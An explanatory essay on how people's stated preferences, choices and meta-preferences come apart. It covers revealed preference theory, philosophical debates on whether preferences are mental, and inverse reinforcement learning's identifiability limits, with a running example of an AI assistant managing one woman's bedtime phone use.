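# What people really care about: stated preferences, behaviour and meta-preferences

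## How what people say, do and care about come apart

A preference ranks one option above another for some person. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, moral philosophers use them to say what makes a life go well for the person living it, and AI researchers try to infer them so that a machine can act on someone's behalf. All of them have to decide what evidence to use. People say what they prefer when asked, act in ways that seem to show preferences, and have opinions about which of their own desires they would rather be without, and these often conflict.

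Suppose Ana says she wants to be asleep by eleven, but most nights she scrolls on her phone until one. She also wishes she didn't feel the pull of the phone at all. An AI assistant that controls the phone and is supposed to serve her could act on any of these. If it goes by her words, it locks the apps at half past ten. If it goes by her behaviour, it keeps the feed full until one, since that is what she usually chooses. A lock would get her to sleep but leave the pull as strong as ever. To fulfil her wish about her own desires, the assistant might have to make the feed duller over some weeks, or find out what the scrolling does for her.

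Ana is invented, but her behaviour is common. Psychologists call it bedtime procrastination, defined in *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) as failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) discusses a diary study in which college students went to bed later than they intended on 54% of nights. They did not make up for it in the morning, and lost up to an hour of sleep.

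Ana's stated preference is what she tells a survey, a friend or an AI assistant. Her revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from her choices. Her wish not to feel the pull is a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have, which to act on, or how to combine or change them.

### Preferences as a ranking

Most formal work starts from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. If Ana finds A at least as good as B, and does not find B at least as good as A, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation:

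- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The person can always compare.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose that at eleven o'clock Ana can sleep, read a novel or scroll. She ranks sleep above the novel and the novel above scrolling. Transitivity then requires her to rank sleep above scrolling, and completeness is satisfied because no pair is left without a verdict. A utility function puts such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes: 3 for sleep, 2 for the novel, 1 for scrolling. The numbers 100, 7 and 1 would do equally well, because only the order carries information. (In particular, they do not measure pleasure, which is what "utility" meant to earlier economists.)

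Suppose that Ana prefers sleep to the novel because she is tired, the novel to scrolling because she thinks it is better for her, and scrolling to sleep because she feels drawn to it. Each preference makes sense by itself, since each rests on a different consideration. Together they form a cycle, which no utility function can represent because sleep would need a higher number than itself. The standard argument that cycles are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up, can end up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less after three trades. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost, which a critic can deny.

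Completeness, the assumption that people either prefer one of any two options or are indifferent between them, looks even more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. She may have no ranking to report.

Ana says she ranks sleep above scrolling, but she behaves as if she ranked scrolling above sleep. Each ranking could be complete and transitive, so we cannot use those two conditions to choose between them.

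Even inferring Ana's ranking from her behaviour takes some care. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person reveals that A is at least as good as B if she ever picks A from a set of options that also contains B. Ana picks scrolling on most nights and sleep on occasional good nights, so the rule taken literally implies that she is indifferent between the two, which hardly anyone would say of her. An observer can count how often she picks each, or treat the good nights as a different situation, but either is the observer's own decision.

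### Ordinary causes of the gap

False beliefs are perhaps the simplest reason people's choices don't match what they care about. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may want safety and mistakenly think the stock is safe, even though her choice suggests a taste for risk. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund.

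Temptation works differently, because the person can know all the facts. Beshears and colleagues show how with a model in which people count whatever happens now at full weight and multiply everything later by a fixed factor, here one half. Their example is an investment that costs 4 units and returns 6 a period later; put Ana's phone in its place. Putting the phone down at eleven costs her 4 units of enjoyment and brings 6 units of rest the next day. At noon both lie in the future, so she halves both:

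−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

She plans an early night. At eleven the cost is immediate and she halves only the benefit:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She keeps scrolling, although neither the phone nor the value of sleep has changed since noon. She ranks her options one way when she plans and another way in the moment, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that an economist cannot tell from her choices alone which ranking represents her interests.

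Habit may lead people to act with little regard to what they want. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave cinema-goers popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. Nobody liked the stale popcorn. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate much less of the stale than the fresh, but those with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box either way, with no statistically significant difference between fresh and stale. When the researchers moved the experiment to a meeting room, people with a strong habit also ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. The preference inferred from someone's behaviour can therefore change with the setting even when their dislike of the food does not.

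People also mispredict their own feelings. Commuters on a train into Chicago had a better journey when they talked to a stranger than when they sat alone, although they had predicted the reverse, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*. In a later London experiment, *Hello, stranger?*, commuters expected a conversation to be pleasant but held back because they thought the other person would not be interested. Their mistake was closer to a false belief about strangers than to a misjudgement of themselves. People's predictions of their feelings can also be fairly accurate. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening how they would feel the next day, and found that they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points on a 100-point scale.

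In all these cases the choices are the suspect evidence. The wish to look good spoils the words instead. Pope (2024), in *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, used location data from the phones of more than two million Americans and estimated that 5% attend services weekly, where about 22% say in surveys that they do. Some of those people may misremember. Others may be giving the answer they think does them credit, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. (They may also sincerely value going, in which case the inflated answer is a poor record of what they do and a fair hint of what they care about.)

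A choice can also mislead us about what someone wants when the options were limited. In *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late*, Nauts, Kamphorst and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 people who often went to bed later than they meant to. Some said they did it on purpose because they felt they deserved some time for themselves. If Ana works all day and looks after children all evening, her only free time is after eleven. Staying up to scroll on her phone then shows that she prefers a late free hour to none, but not whether she would rather have one at six, because she doesn't have that option.

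Sometimes the person has never considered the matter. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. Six months after joining the company, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them unless they objected. Some of this difference arises because employees procrastinate or treat the default as advice. But a worker with no view about retirement saving would also keep the default, so her membership of the plan would reflect the company's decision rather than any preference of hers.

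Ana could fit several of these headings, and we can't tell which from her bedtime. Some of the people Nauts and colleagues interviewed had lost track of the time, and others stayed up because they thought they wouldn't fall asleep if they went to bed earlier. A reminder at half past ten might be enough for someone who loses track of time. It would do little for someone who stays up to have her one free hour, and it might harm someone who lies awake.

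### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about what Ana "really" wants tend to mix up three questions. Is a preference a pattern in her choices or a judgement in her mind? How can anyone find out what her preferences are? And which of them should guide a friend, a doctor or a piece of software acting for her?

It is easy to switch between meanings of "prefers" without noticing. For example, someone might argue that Ana scrolls every night, so she prefers scrolling, so a good assistant should help her scroll. This sounds convincing only because "prefers" changes meaning between the two steps. If it only describes the pattern in her choices, the first step is true almost by definition, but the second does not follow, because what Ana usually does does not settle what anyone should do for her. If it means that she judges scrolling to be better, the second step is more plausible,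 but the first needs evidence, and each of the causes above is a reason to doubt it.

The answers can also vary independently. Someone can hold that preferences are judgements in the mind, that choices are still the best evidence of them, and that an assistant should nevertheless decline to act on a few. "True preference" is the usual name for whatever ought to count as what the person really wants, but using the term doesn't imply that any such thing exists. Beshears and colleagues use "normative preferences" for those that represent a person's actual interests, and they are willing to infer these directly from behaviour in easy cases, such as a ten-year-old picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla.

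People choose partly out of concern for others, or for justice, or because of a promise, and such choices may leave them worse off without being mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this point to the economist Amartya Sen. A theory that ties preference closely to choice therefore has trouble tying it as closely to the person's own welfare. What Ana wants can differ from what would be good for her, even on a night when she is thinking clearly.

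### Machines that learn goals from people

These questions became practical once developers began building systems that take their goals from human data. Developers train AI assistants on people's ratings of responses, and also invite users to describe what they want in a settings page. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these two sources for 1,396 people. Participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated answers from 21 language models. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the qualities it had asked about. People who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other users saw as strong on it, but their stated priorities gave little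 information about the concrete features they rewarded in their ratings. A system trained on the ratings learns those features too.

Misunderstanding what someone wants matters more when an AI system acts for them than when it only answers. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an enormous layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. To test whether choices would guide an agent better than instructions, they had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only a person's 13 earlier choices matched 74% of that person's later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the instructions. Two earlier choices were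 enough to do as well as the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the choices, so much of the problem was in how people wrote theirs. When people had to pick one of the two agents, they were no better than chance at picking the one that served them better.

The gap of three points is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with their written instructions. The scoring method matters more for Ana. Ellis and Huang counted an agent as right when it matched what the person went on to choose, which is reasonable for lotteries, where few people wish they had different tastes. But by the same measure, an agent that managed Ana's evenings would be counted as right for predicting that she will scroll until one in the morning.

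## Preferences as patterns of choice or as judgements in the mind

An agent that correctly predicts Ana's scrolling may or may not have learned what she prefers, depending on what a preference is. Many economists treat a preference as just a pattern in someone's choices, so an agent that has learned the pattern has learned the preference. Most philosophers of economics think a preference is a state of mind that helps produce the choices, in which case an observer could record every choice correctly and still get the preference wrong.

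### Samuelson's proposal

Nobody could measure utility in its old sense of pleasure, so economists turned to rankings, though they still thought of a ranking as something in the buyer's mind (as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts). The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to drop the reference to the mind as well. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he observed that economists assumed, roughly, that the more apples someone already has, the less bread she will give up for another. He asked why anyone should believe this, except that it led to plausible predictions about what people buy. If purchases were the only evidence for this claim about tastes, economists might as well start with what people buy.

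The lecture notes *Revealed Preference* give the modern definition. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to a basket y if someone bought x when she could have afforded y. Samuelson's restriction, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that this must never hold in both directions. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and the baskets differ, then y is not directly revealed preferred to x. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. If Ana buys x at prices p and y at prices q, the axiom requires:

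if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

If a consumer bought x when she could have afforded y, she should buy y later only when x costs more than she is spending.

Suppose Ana spends 10 dollars a week on apples and bread. Basket A holds four kilos of apples and two loaves, and basket B holds two kilos and four loaves.

| | Apples, per kilo | Bread, per loaf | Cost of A | Cost of B | Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
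| First week | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Second week, axiom holds | 3 | 1 | 14 | 10 | B |
| Second week, axiom fails | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | B |

In the first week she pays 10 dollars for A when B would have cost 8, which reveals a preference for A. If apples then go up to 3 dollars, buying B is consistent with that preference, because A now costs 14 and she has only 10. Suppose instead that apples fall to 1 dollar and bread rises to 2. She buys B for 10 and leaves A, which costs only 8. Each basket is now directly revealed preferred to the other. Indifference doesn't explain these choices, since each week the other basket would have left her 2 dollars for more food. Perhaps she had guests who eat a lot of bread, or her tastes changed. The economist can conclude only that no single, unchanging ranking of these baskets produced both purchases.

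Samuelson's axiom yielded almost everything the older theory did. In 1950 Houthakker supplied the rest with a stronger axiom that also rules out longer cycles of preference, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. An economist can therefore check a shopper's receipts for consistency, fit a utility function to them and predict what the shopper will buy at new prices, without assuming anything about what goes on in the shopper's mind.

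Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that needing no such opinion is an advantage. People choose out of habit, after long thought, on impulse or from a sense of duty, and psychologists disagree about how these work. A theory of consistent choice covers all of them, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in 2008, defending what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, summarise this position as admitting only choices as evidence and treating two theories that imply the same choices as the same theory.

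The behavioural view treats "preference" as a technical term. As Beck points out, an economist who holds this view can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, and mean something about her state of mind, without contradicting herself. In the technical sense, "Ana prefers scrolling to sleep at eleven" summarises what Ana chooses to do at that hour. An assistant that followed the strict version of this view would need only her phone's log and a list of what else she could have been doing, and would not use her remark that she wants an early night.

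### What he thought was in the glass

Suppose a man chooses a glass of wine over water, not knowing that someone has put cyanide in the wine. The economist David Friedman (2006), in *Should Irrational Preferences Count*, uses a case like this to question whether wanting something shows that it is good to have it. The case also raises a problem for defining preferences as patterns of choice. By that definition the man prefers poison to water, but he thought he was choosing plain wine. Anyone who predicted from his choice that he would drink from a bottle labelled as poison would be wrong.

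Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives a less deadly version. Tony and Vincent are both eating at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but believes it is closed tonight. Their behaviour is the same and their preferences are opposite. Samuelson's theory avoided the difficulty by assuming that shoppers know exactly what they are buying. Without that assumption the economist has to find out what people believe, and behaviour is a poor guide to beliefs unless their preferences are already known. Tony's presence at Bella Napoli suggests that he thinks Vesuvio is closed only to someone who knows that he likes Vesuvio better. (AI researchers have since proved a related result about inferring a person's goals from behaviour.)

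The obvious repair is to add beliefs to the theory. Guala thinks this is good science but that it gives up the behaviourist's original aim of a theory without mental states. Thoma (2020) replies, in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, that the economist needs mental states only to describe the options. The man's options were a glass he took to be wine and a glass he took to be water, rather than poison and water, and his preference is still just his choice between them. Likewise, Tony chose from a list that did not include Vesuvio.

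Thoma sets two conditions on how to describe options. The description must fit what the person believes about the options and include any feature she perceives that affects her choice. If Ana thinks it is twenty past eleven when it is twenty to one, her option is "ten more minutes on the phone at twenty past eleven". The assistant should not record that she prefers scrolling after midnight, since she may never have made that choice. Neither condition involves her motives. This version would let an assistant use what Ana says about the time, or what she thought the alternatives were, while ignoring what she says about how much she values sleep.

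Beck objects to the second condition. If a feature affects Ana's choice, the natural explanation is that she cares about it. She would put the phone down if she had already had an hour to herself that day, so "her first free hour" belongs in the description of the option, whereas the colour of the phone case doesn't. An economist who works out which features belong in the description has therefore worked out what motivates her, without calling it that. Beck concludes that Thoma's proposal requires the same information as rival proposals that mention preferences openly.

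This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Thoma. An observer could find the relevant features by changing one thing at a time and recording what Ana does, without a theory of why she does it. But an evening has endless features, and an observer who doesn't want to test them all will start with the ones Ana seems to care about.

A second objection is that if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it can't explain those choices. Saying that Ana scrolls because she prefers to scroll would amount to saying that she scrolls because she scrolls. A defender can answer that one choice may cause another. Beck tests this reply with the example of someone who picks coffee over tea. She will normally also pick a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If something interfered with her hand during the first choice and she ended up with tea, she would presumably still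 bet on coffee, because whatever in her normally produces both choices is unchanged. Most people mean that underlying cause when they talk about her preference.

People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Marty may prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. A behaviourist can say that Marty would choose this if he could. The philosopher Daniel Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice isn't behaviour. A claim about what Marty would do if he believed he had the choice describes his current disposition, which Hausman counts as a state of mind.

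### Hausman's total evaluations

Hausman thinks preferences, as economists use the word, are "total subjective comparative evaluations". An evaluation ranks things as better or worse and influences what a person does. A preference is comparative because it sets one option against another. Ana can want both to sleep and to scroll, but she cannot prefer each to the other. A preference is subjective because it belongs to a person and ranks the options as that person understands them, which is why the man at the table can prefer his glass to water without preferring cyanide. It is total because it includes enjoyment, health, promises, politeness and everything else that affects the person's choice, apart from beliefs and the limits on what the person can do. A ranking only by enjoyment, or only by what is best for the person, would be partial.

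"Total" does not mean careful. Hausman allows that a total ranking may rest on a whim and fall apart after a minute's thought.

Under Hausman's definition, nobody knowingly does something while preferring not to, although in ordinary speech people can. Beck notes that the definition leaves no room for choices against one's preferences. So if Ana scrolls when she knows what time it is and knows she could go to bed, scrolling is at the top of her total ranking at that moment. When she says at lunch that sleep is better, she may be reporting the ranking she has at lunch, a partial ranking (sleep is better for her health), or the ranking she wishes she had at night. The best-known mental view therefore agrees with the behavioural view about what Ana prefers at eleven, at least when she isn't mistaken about anything. An assistant that uses the mental view can still treat her words as evidence,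 but it has to work out which ranking they describe.

Thoma doubts that people have mental states of the kind Hausman describes. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "tea on the morning of an important meeting" and "coffee on a morning with nothing much on". But on the quiet morning the woman just wanted coffee and formed no opinion about meetings. Thoma argues that the preferences in economists' models are much more fine-grained than ordinary desires, so it is better to read those preferences as descriptions of behaviour and infer the ordinary desires from the pattern.

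Beck replies that a preference needn't be a conscious thought. It could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on quiet mornings and would lead her to choose tea before a meeting, including the parts that are inactive most days. An observer who sees her only on quiet mornings might conclude that she always prefers coffee to tea. That accurately summarises what she has done so far, but it is wrong about the mechanism, as her choice before the next meeting will show. An assistant that has only watched Ana on working days could make the same mistake about her preferences when her holiday starts.

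Hausman answers more simply that nobody's ranking is independent of context, whether it is inferred from the mind or from behaviour. The woman chose coffee one day and tea the next, and those choices are just as coarse as her desires. Both sides idealise preferences as context-free, and an economist can add detail about meetings or sore throats when a prediction requires it. The fine detail in the ranking therefore comes from the model and gives no reason to favour behaviour over judgement. That seems correct, although it also means that the model's ranking doesn't exactly match any real person's preferences.

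### Are preferences as real as electrons?

Dietrich and List argue that preferences should be treated like the unobservable things in physics. The best theories of economic decisions include a ranking or utility function whose role is to motivate action. In an ordinary science, researchers provisionally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. For example, physicists' standard theory required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. If economics is an ordinary science, economists should accept that preferences exist too. And since having this role in a person is a mark of a mental state, they should take preferences to be mental states.

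The argument depends on distinguishing evidence from what it is evidence of. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could accept only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something in the mind, as the word "revealed" suggests. Dietrich and List also reject this restriction on evidence, because sciences regularly find new ways to observe things. Dietrich and List would admit verbal reports, physiological data and sometimes introspection.

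Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen to show why evidence beyond choices is useful. A dinner guest who likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. He has picked medium when small was available and small when medium was available, which breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. He could be following a rule of manners, trying to win his host's approval, or acting on an elaborate preference about apples in company. All three explanations fit his choices. Dietrich and List think there is a fact about which is correct, and that one sensible way to find out is to ask him.

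The comparison with electrons overstates how well preferences can be measured, though. Physicists have measured the electron's charge by several independent methods and got the same answer. The two main ways to measure preferences are through people's words and their choices, and the examples of bedtimes and church attendance show how much the results can differ. They might differ because of distortions such as temptation or the wish to look good, or because there is no single thing to measure. Dietrich and List say that a theory may simplify a mental state as a physical theory simplifies a planet, which accounts for the first possibility better than the second.

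On their view, Ana's assistant can use any kind of evidence, including the log, her lunchtime remark, her mood the next morning and, if she agrees to share it, her heart rate. How much weight each deserves is an empirical question.

### Dispositions with many causes

Guala rejects both labels. He takes a preference to be a disposition, which is a tendency to do a certain thing given certain circumstances, including certain beliefs. Fragility is also a disposition, and one can know that a vase is fragile, and handle it accordingly, without knowing what happens inside it when it breaks.

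The same disposition can have different causes at different times. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offered it to him, his stomach turned. The time after that, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala says Tony had a preference against pepperoni pizza throughout.

Sometimes the cause isn't psychological at all. Guala imagines a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

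- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

The committee votes on two candidates at a time. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the committee's is circular. Psychology does little to explain this cycle because the voting rule produces it, and the university would have to change the rule to remove it. A single car buyer can have the same kind of cycle if she compares two cars at a time and always picks the one that wins on most of comfort, speed and price. Her cycle comes from a mental shortcut, so presenting the cars differently might help. Guala matches the type of explanation to the type of chooser with the slogan "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Economists also apply the theory of choice to households, and biologists apply it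 to hermit crabs, which are less willing to leave a good shell than a poor one when they get electric shocks.

Hausman largely accepts this. He grants that committees, crabs and robots can have preferences whose causes are nothing like a person's. He therefore limits his account to human beings, but maintains that it holds for them.

On Guala's view, an assistant may use any evidence about Ana's dispositions and what triggers them. His point about groups matters if her whole household shares the tablet. In one of his examples, a family spends half its holidays in the mountains and half by the sea because the partners prefer different places and agreed to split the time. No member of the family wants this mixture for its own sake. If an assistant learned "likes variety" from the shared account and booked a trip for one partner on that basis, it would be wrong about both partners' preferences.

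Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, thinks economics does not need an explicit definition of preferences of the kind Hausman wants, and that searching for one is a mistake. He holds that the term gets its meaning from its role in the theory's axioms and from how economists use those axioms to explain and predict. He accepts that Hausman has described a useful model of the theory, but denies that economists use Hausman's definition or should use it.

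Angner objects that nobody goes through the enormous calculation that a total evaluation would seem to require. Hausman agrees that nobody does, but he answers that calling a preference total means only that everything that affects choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the preference. It doesn't imply anything about how the ranking came about, and a complete ranking of everything is an idealisation that works tolerably well when the options are few. Angner also points out that the economists who built the modern theory deliberately took preferences as given and refused to connect them with anything mental. Hausman thinks those economists misdescribed their own work.

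He also thinks the definition has a practical use. Someone's past votes between two candidates help predict how she will vote between two new ones only if those votes are evidence of what she thinks of policies and people. An economist who treated preferences only as choices could not use the old election to predict her vote in the new one. Angner could reply that economists can make this connection without first agreeing on what a preference is, and they plainly do. His view would leave Ana's assistant free to use whatever helps it explain and predict what she does.

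### What would change for the assistant

Part of this dispute is about words. Guala, Hausman, and Dietrich and List agree that something about Ana combines with her beliefs to make her scroll, that her choices are evidence of it, and that other evidence may help. Whether we call it mental makes no difference to what an assistant should do with her phone. Guala denies that the dispute is only about terminology, because economists who object to "mentalism" usually object to using psychology in their models. But that is a question about which models work, and comparing their predictions can settle it. Even the belief objection matters much less in practice once behaviourists accept Thoma's repair. On any of these views, an assistant would have reason to find out whether Ana had realised how late it was.

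If Ana is fully aware of what she is doing, Thoma, Hausman and Guala can all say that she prefers scrolling at eleven, but none of the definitions settles whether the assistant should act on that preference or lock the phone.

The rule about evidence does make a difference, because an assistant that counts only choices as evidence will ignore Ana when she says at breakfast that she regrets last night. Beck defends the use of regret with another of Guala's cases. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood's Christmas fair, but Tony is sorry that it won't take place, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony would probably contribute if he thought that others would. An observer who takes his regret seriously can predict this before anyone else gives, whereas one who looks only at donations has to wait until it happens. A behaviourist could treat the expression of regret as behaviour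 that happens to predict later choices. That would work, but it abandons the rule that only choices count, and it doesn't explain why regret is the behaviour to look at.

Evidence from choices alone works well when the future resembles the past, as it did in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, but Ana's assistant may have to deal with evenings unlike any in its log. *Conditional revealed preference*, a LessWrong post, argues that a claim about someone's real values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, such as when she has different information. By that test the log is weak evidence, because it fits several explanations of Ana's late nights. The assistant could try a clock on the screen, or a free hour at six, for a few weeks and see whether her bedtime changes. It could also ask her, which takes a minute, and use the trial to check her answer.

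## Why behaviour alone does not determine what someone wants

Ana's phone log fits several explanations of her late nights, and a longer log would presumably rule some of them out. But even someone who knew what Ana would do in every possible situation could attribute any goal to her, as long as they were free to say how well or badly she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that AI systems that learn goals from people therefore need assumptions they can't get from observation, however much they observe.

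### Inferring rewards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a computer finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way. The computer starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. It is useful because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward function down. (What is the score for a well-scrambled egg?)

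Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with the models economists fit to repeated choices, and find that the two fields independently developed very similar mathematics. Both apply Samuelson's idea of inferring preferences from choices to sequences of actions whose consequences come later. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations that used it improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

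Drivers sometimes take the slow road for no reason, and Ana sometimes goes to bed on time. Most algorithms allow for this by assuming that people choose better options with higher probability. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality, and Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of the field's three standard models, along with perfect rationality and a close relative of the noisy kind. The probability of choosing option a is

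P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over all options b

Here Q(a) is the total reward, now and later, that the person can expect from choosing a. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose scrolling is worth 3 to Ana, sleep is worth 2, and β is 1. Then she scrolls with probability e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / 27.5, or about 73%. An algorithm runs this calculation backwards. If the log has her scrolling on 80% of nights, then

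β × (Q(scroll) − Q(sleep)) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

so scrolling is worth 1.39 more than sleep if β is 1, and 0.69 more if β is 2. The log can't settle which, but this hardly matters, since scrolling comes out ahead either way. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a wrong guess about the noise only rescales the reward. Adding 10 to the value of both options would also leave her choices unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general version: even when the observer knows how someone plans, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a shift that depends on the situation she is in. Researchers have known about these ambiguities for a long time and mostly don't worry about them.

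The formula handles Ana's occasional good nights better than the rule that made her indifferent between sleep and scrolling. But it also implies that when two options are always available, she values the one she picks more often. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. Random noise can explain why someone occasionally chooses the worse option, but not why they make the same mistake every night.

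### Any goal fits any behaviour

The natural response is to drop the assumption that people are nearly rational, and to infer how they make decisions at the same time as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this is possible. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, and a planner p, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. Her behaviour is a policy π, which lists what she does in each situation. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) that produces it:

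p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations she will never meet. So if the observer can't find the right explanation, it isn't for lack of data.

In a simplified version of Ana's policy, she scrolls on ordinary nights and sleeps on the night before an early flight. One explanation is the kind of temptation described earlier, in which people count whatever happens now in full and halve the value of everything later. Suppose scrolling is worth 4 to her now, and sleep gives her rest worth 6 the next day, or 10 if she has a flight to catch. On an ordinary night she compares 4 with ½ × 6 = 3 and scrolls. Before a flight she compares 4 with ½ × 10 = 5 and sleeps. Together, these values and the halving rule reproduce her policy, and most people would find this explanation sensible.

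For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose someone claims that Ana's only goal in life is to have green walls. She has never bought any paint, but the claim still fits her behaviour if her planner turns every goal into her actual routine. Such a planner would make Ana hopeless at getting what she wants, but an observer who makes no assumptions about her planner has no reason to think she isn't.

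Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the assistant can't reliably hedge by doing something tolerable whatever Ana wants. They use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted reward signals. The regret of a course of action is the best total reward available minus the total it achieves. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

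Suppose that under one reward function, locking the phone is worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth −1, so the worst possible regret is 2. Reversing the signs gives a second function, under which locking the phone is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth 1. An assistant that locks the phone has a regret of 0 under the first function and 2 under the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 under both. The two regrets always add up to 2, because the best outcome under one function is the worst under the other, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. Ana's behaviour fits both functions, so watching her doesn't help the assistant choose between them.

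### Why simplicity doesn't help

The planner that produces Ana's routine from any goal seems contrived. Scientists can always invent silly explanations that fit the data, and they normally rule these out by preferring simpler ones. Surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and goal that are about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and a further pair that reverses the sensible explanation.

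| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she acts on it | What an assistant would do if it pursued that goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 4 for scrolling, 6 or 10 for rest | Halves whatever comes later, picks the highest total | Get her to bed on both nights |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows her routine whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate score | Help her do what she already does |
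| Fully perverse | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate score | Stop her scrolling on ordinary nights and sleeping before flights |
| Sensible, signs reversed | −4 for scrolling, −6 or −10 for rest | Halves whatever comes later, picks the lowest total | Keep her awake and away from the phone |

All five produce the same behaviour. For example, with the signs reversed, Ana compares −4 with −3 on an ordinary night, picks the lower number and scrolls.

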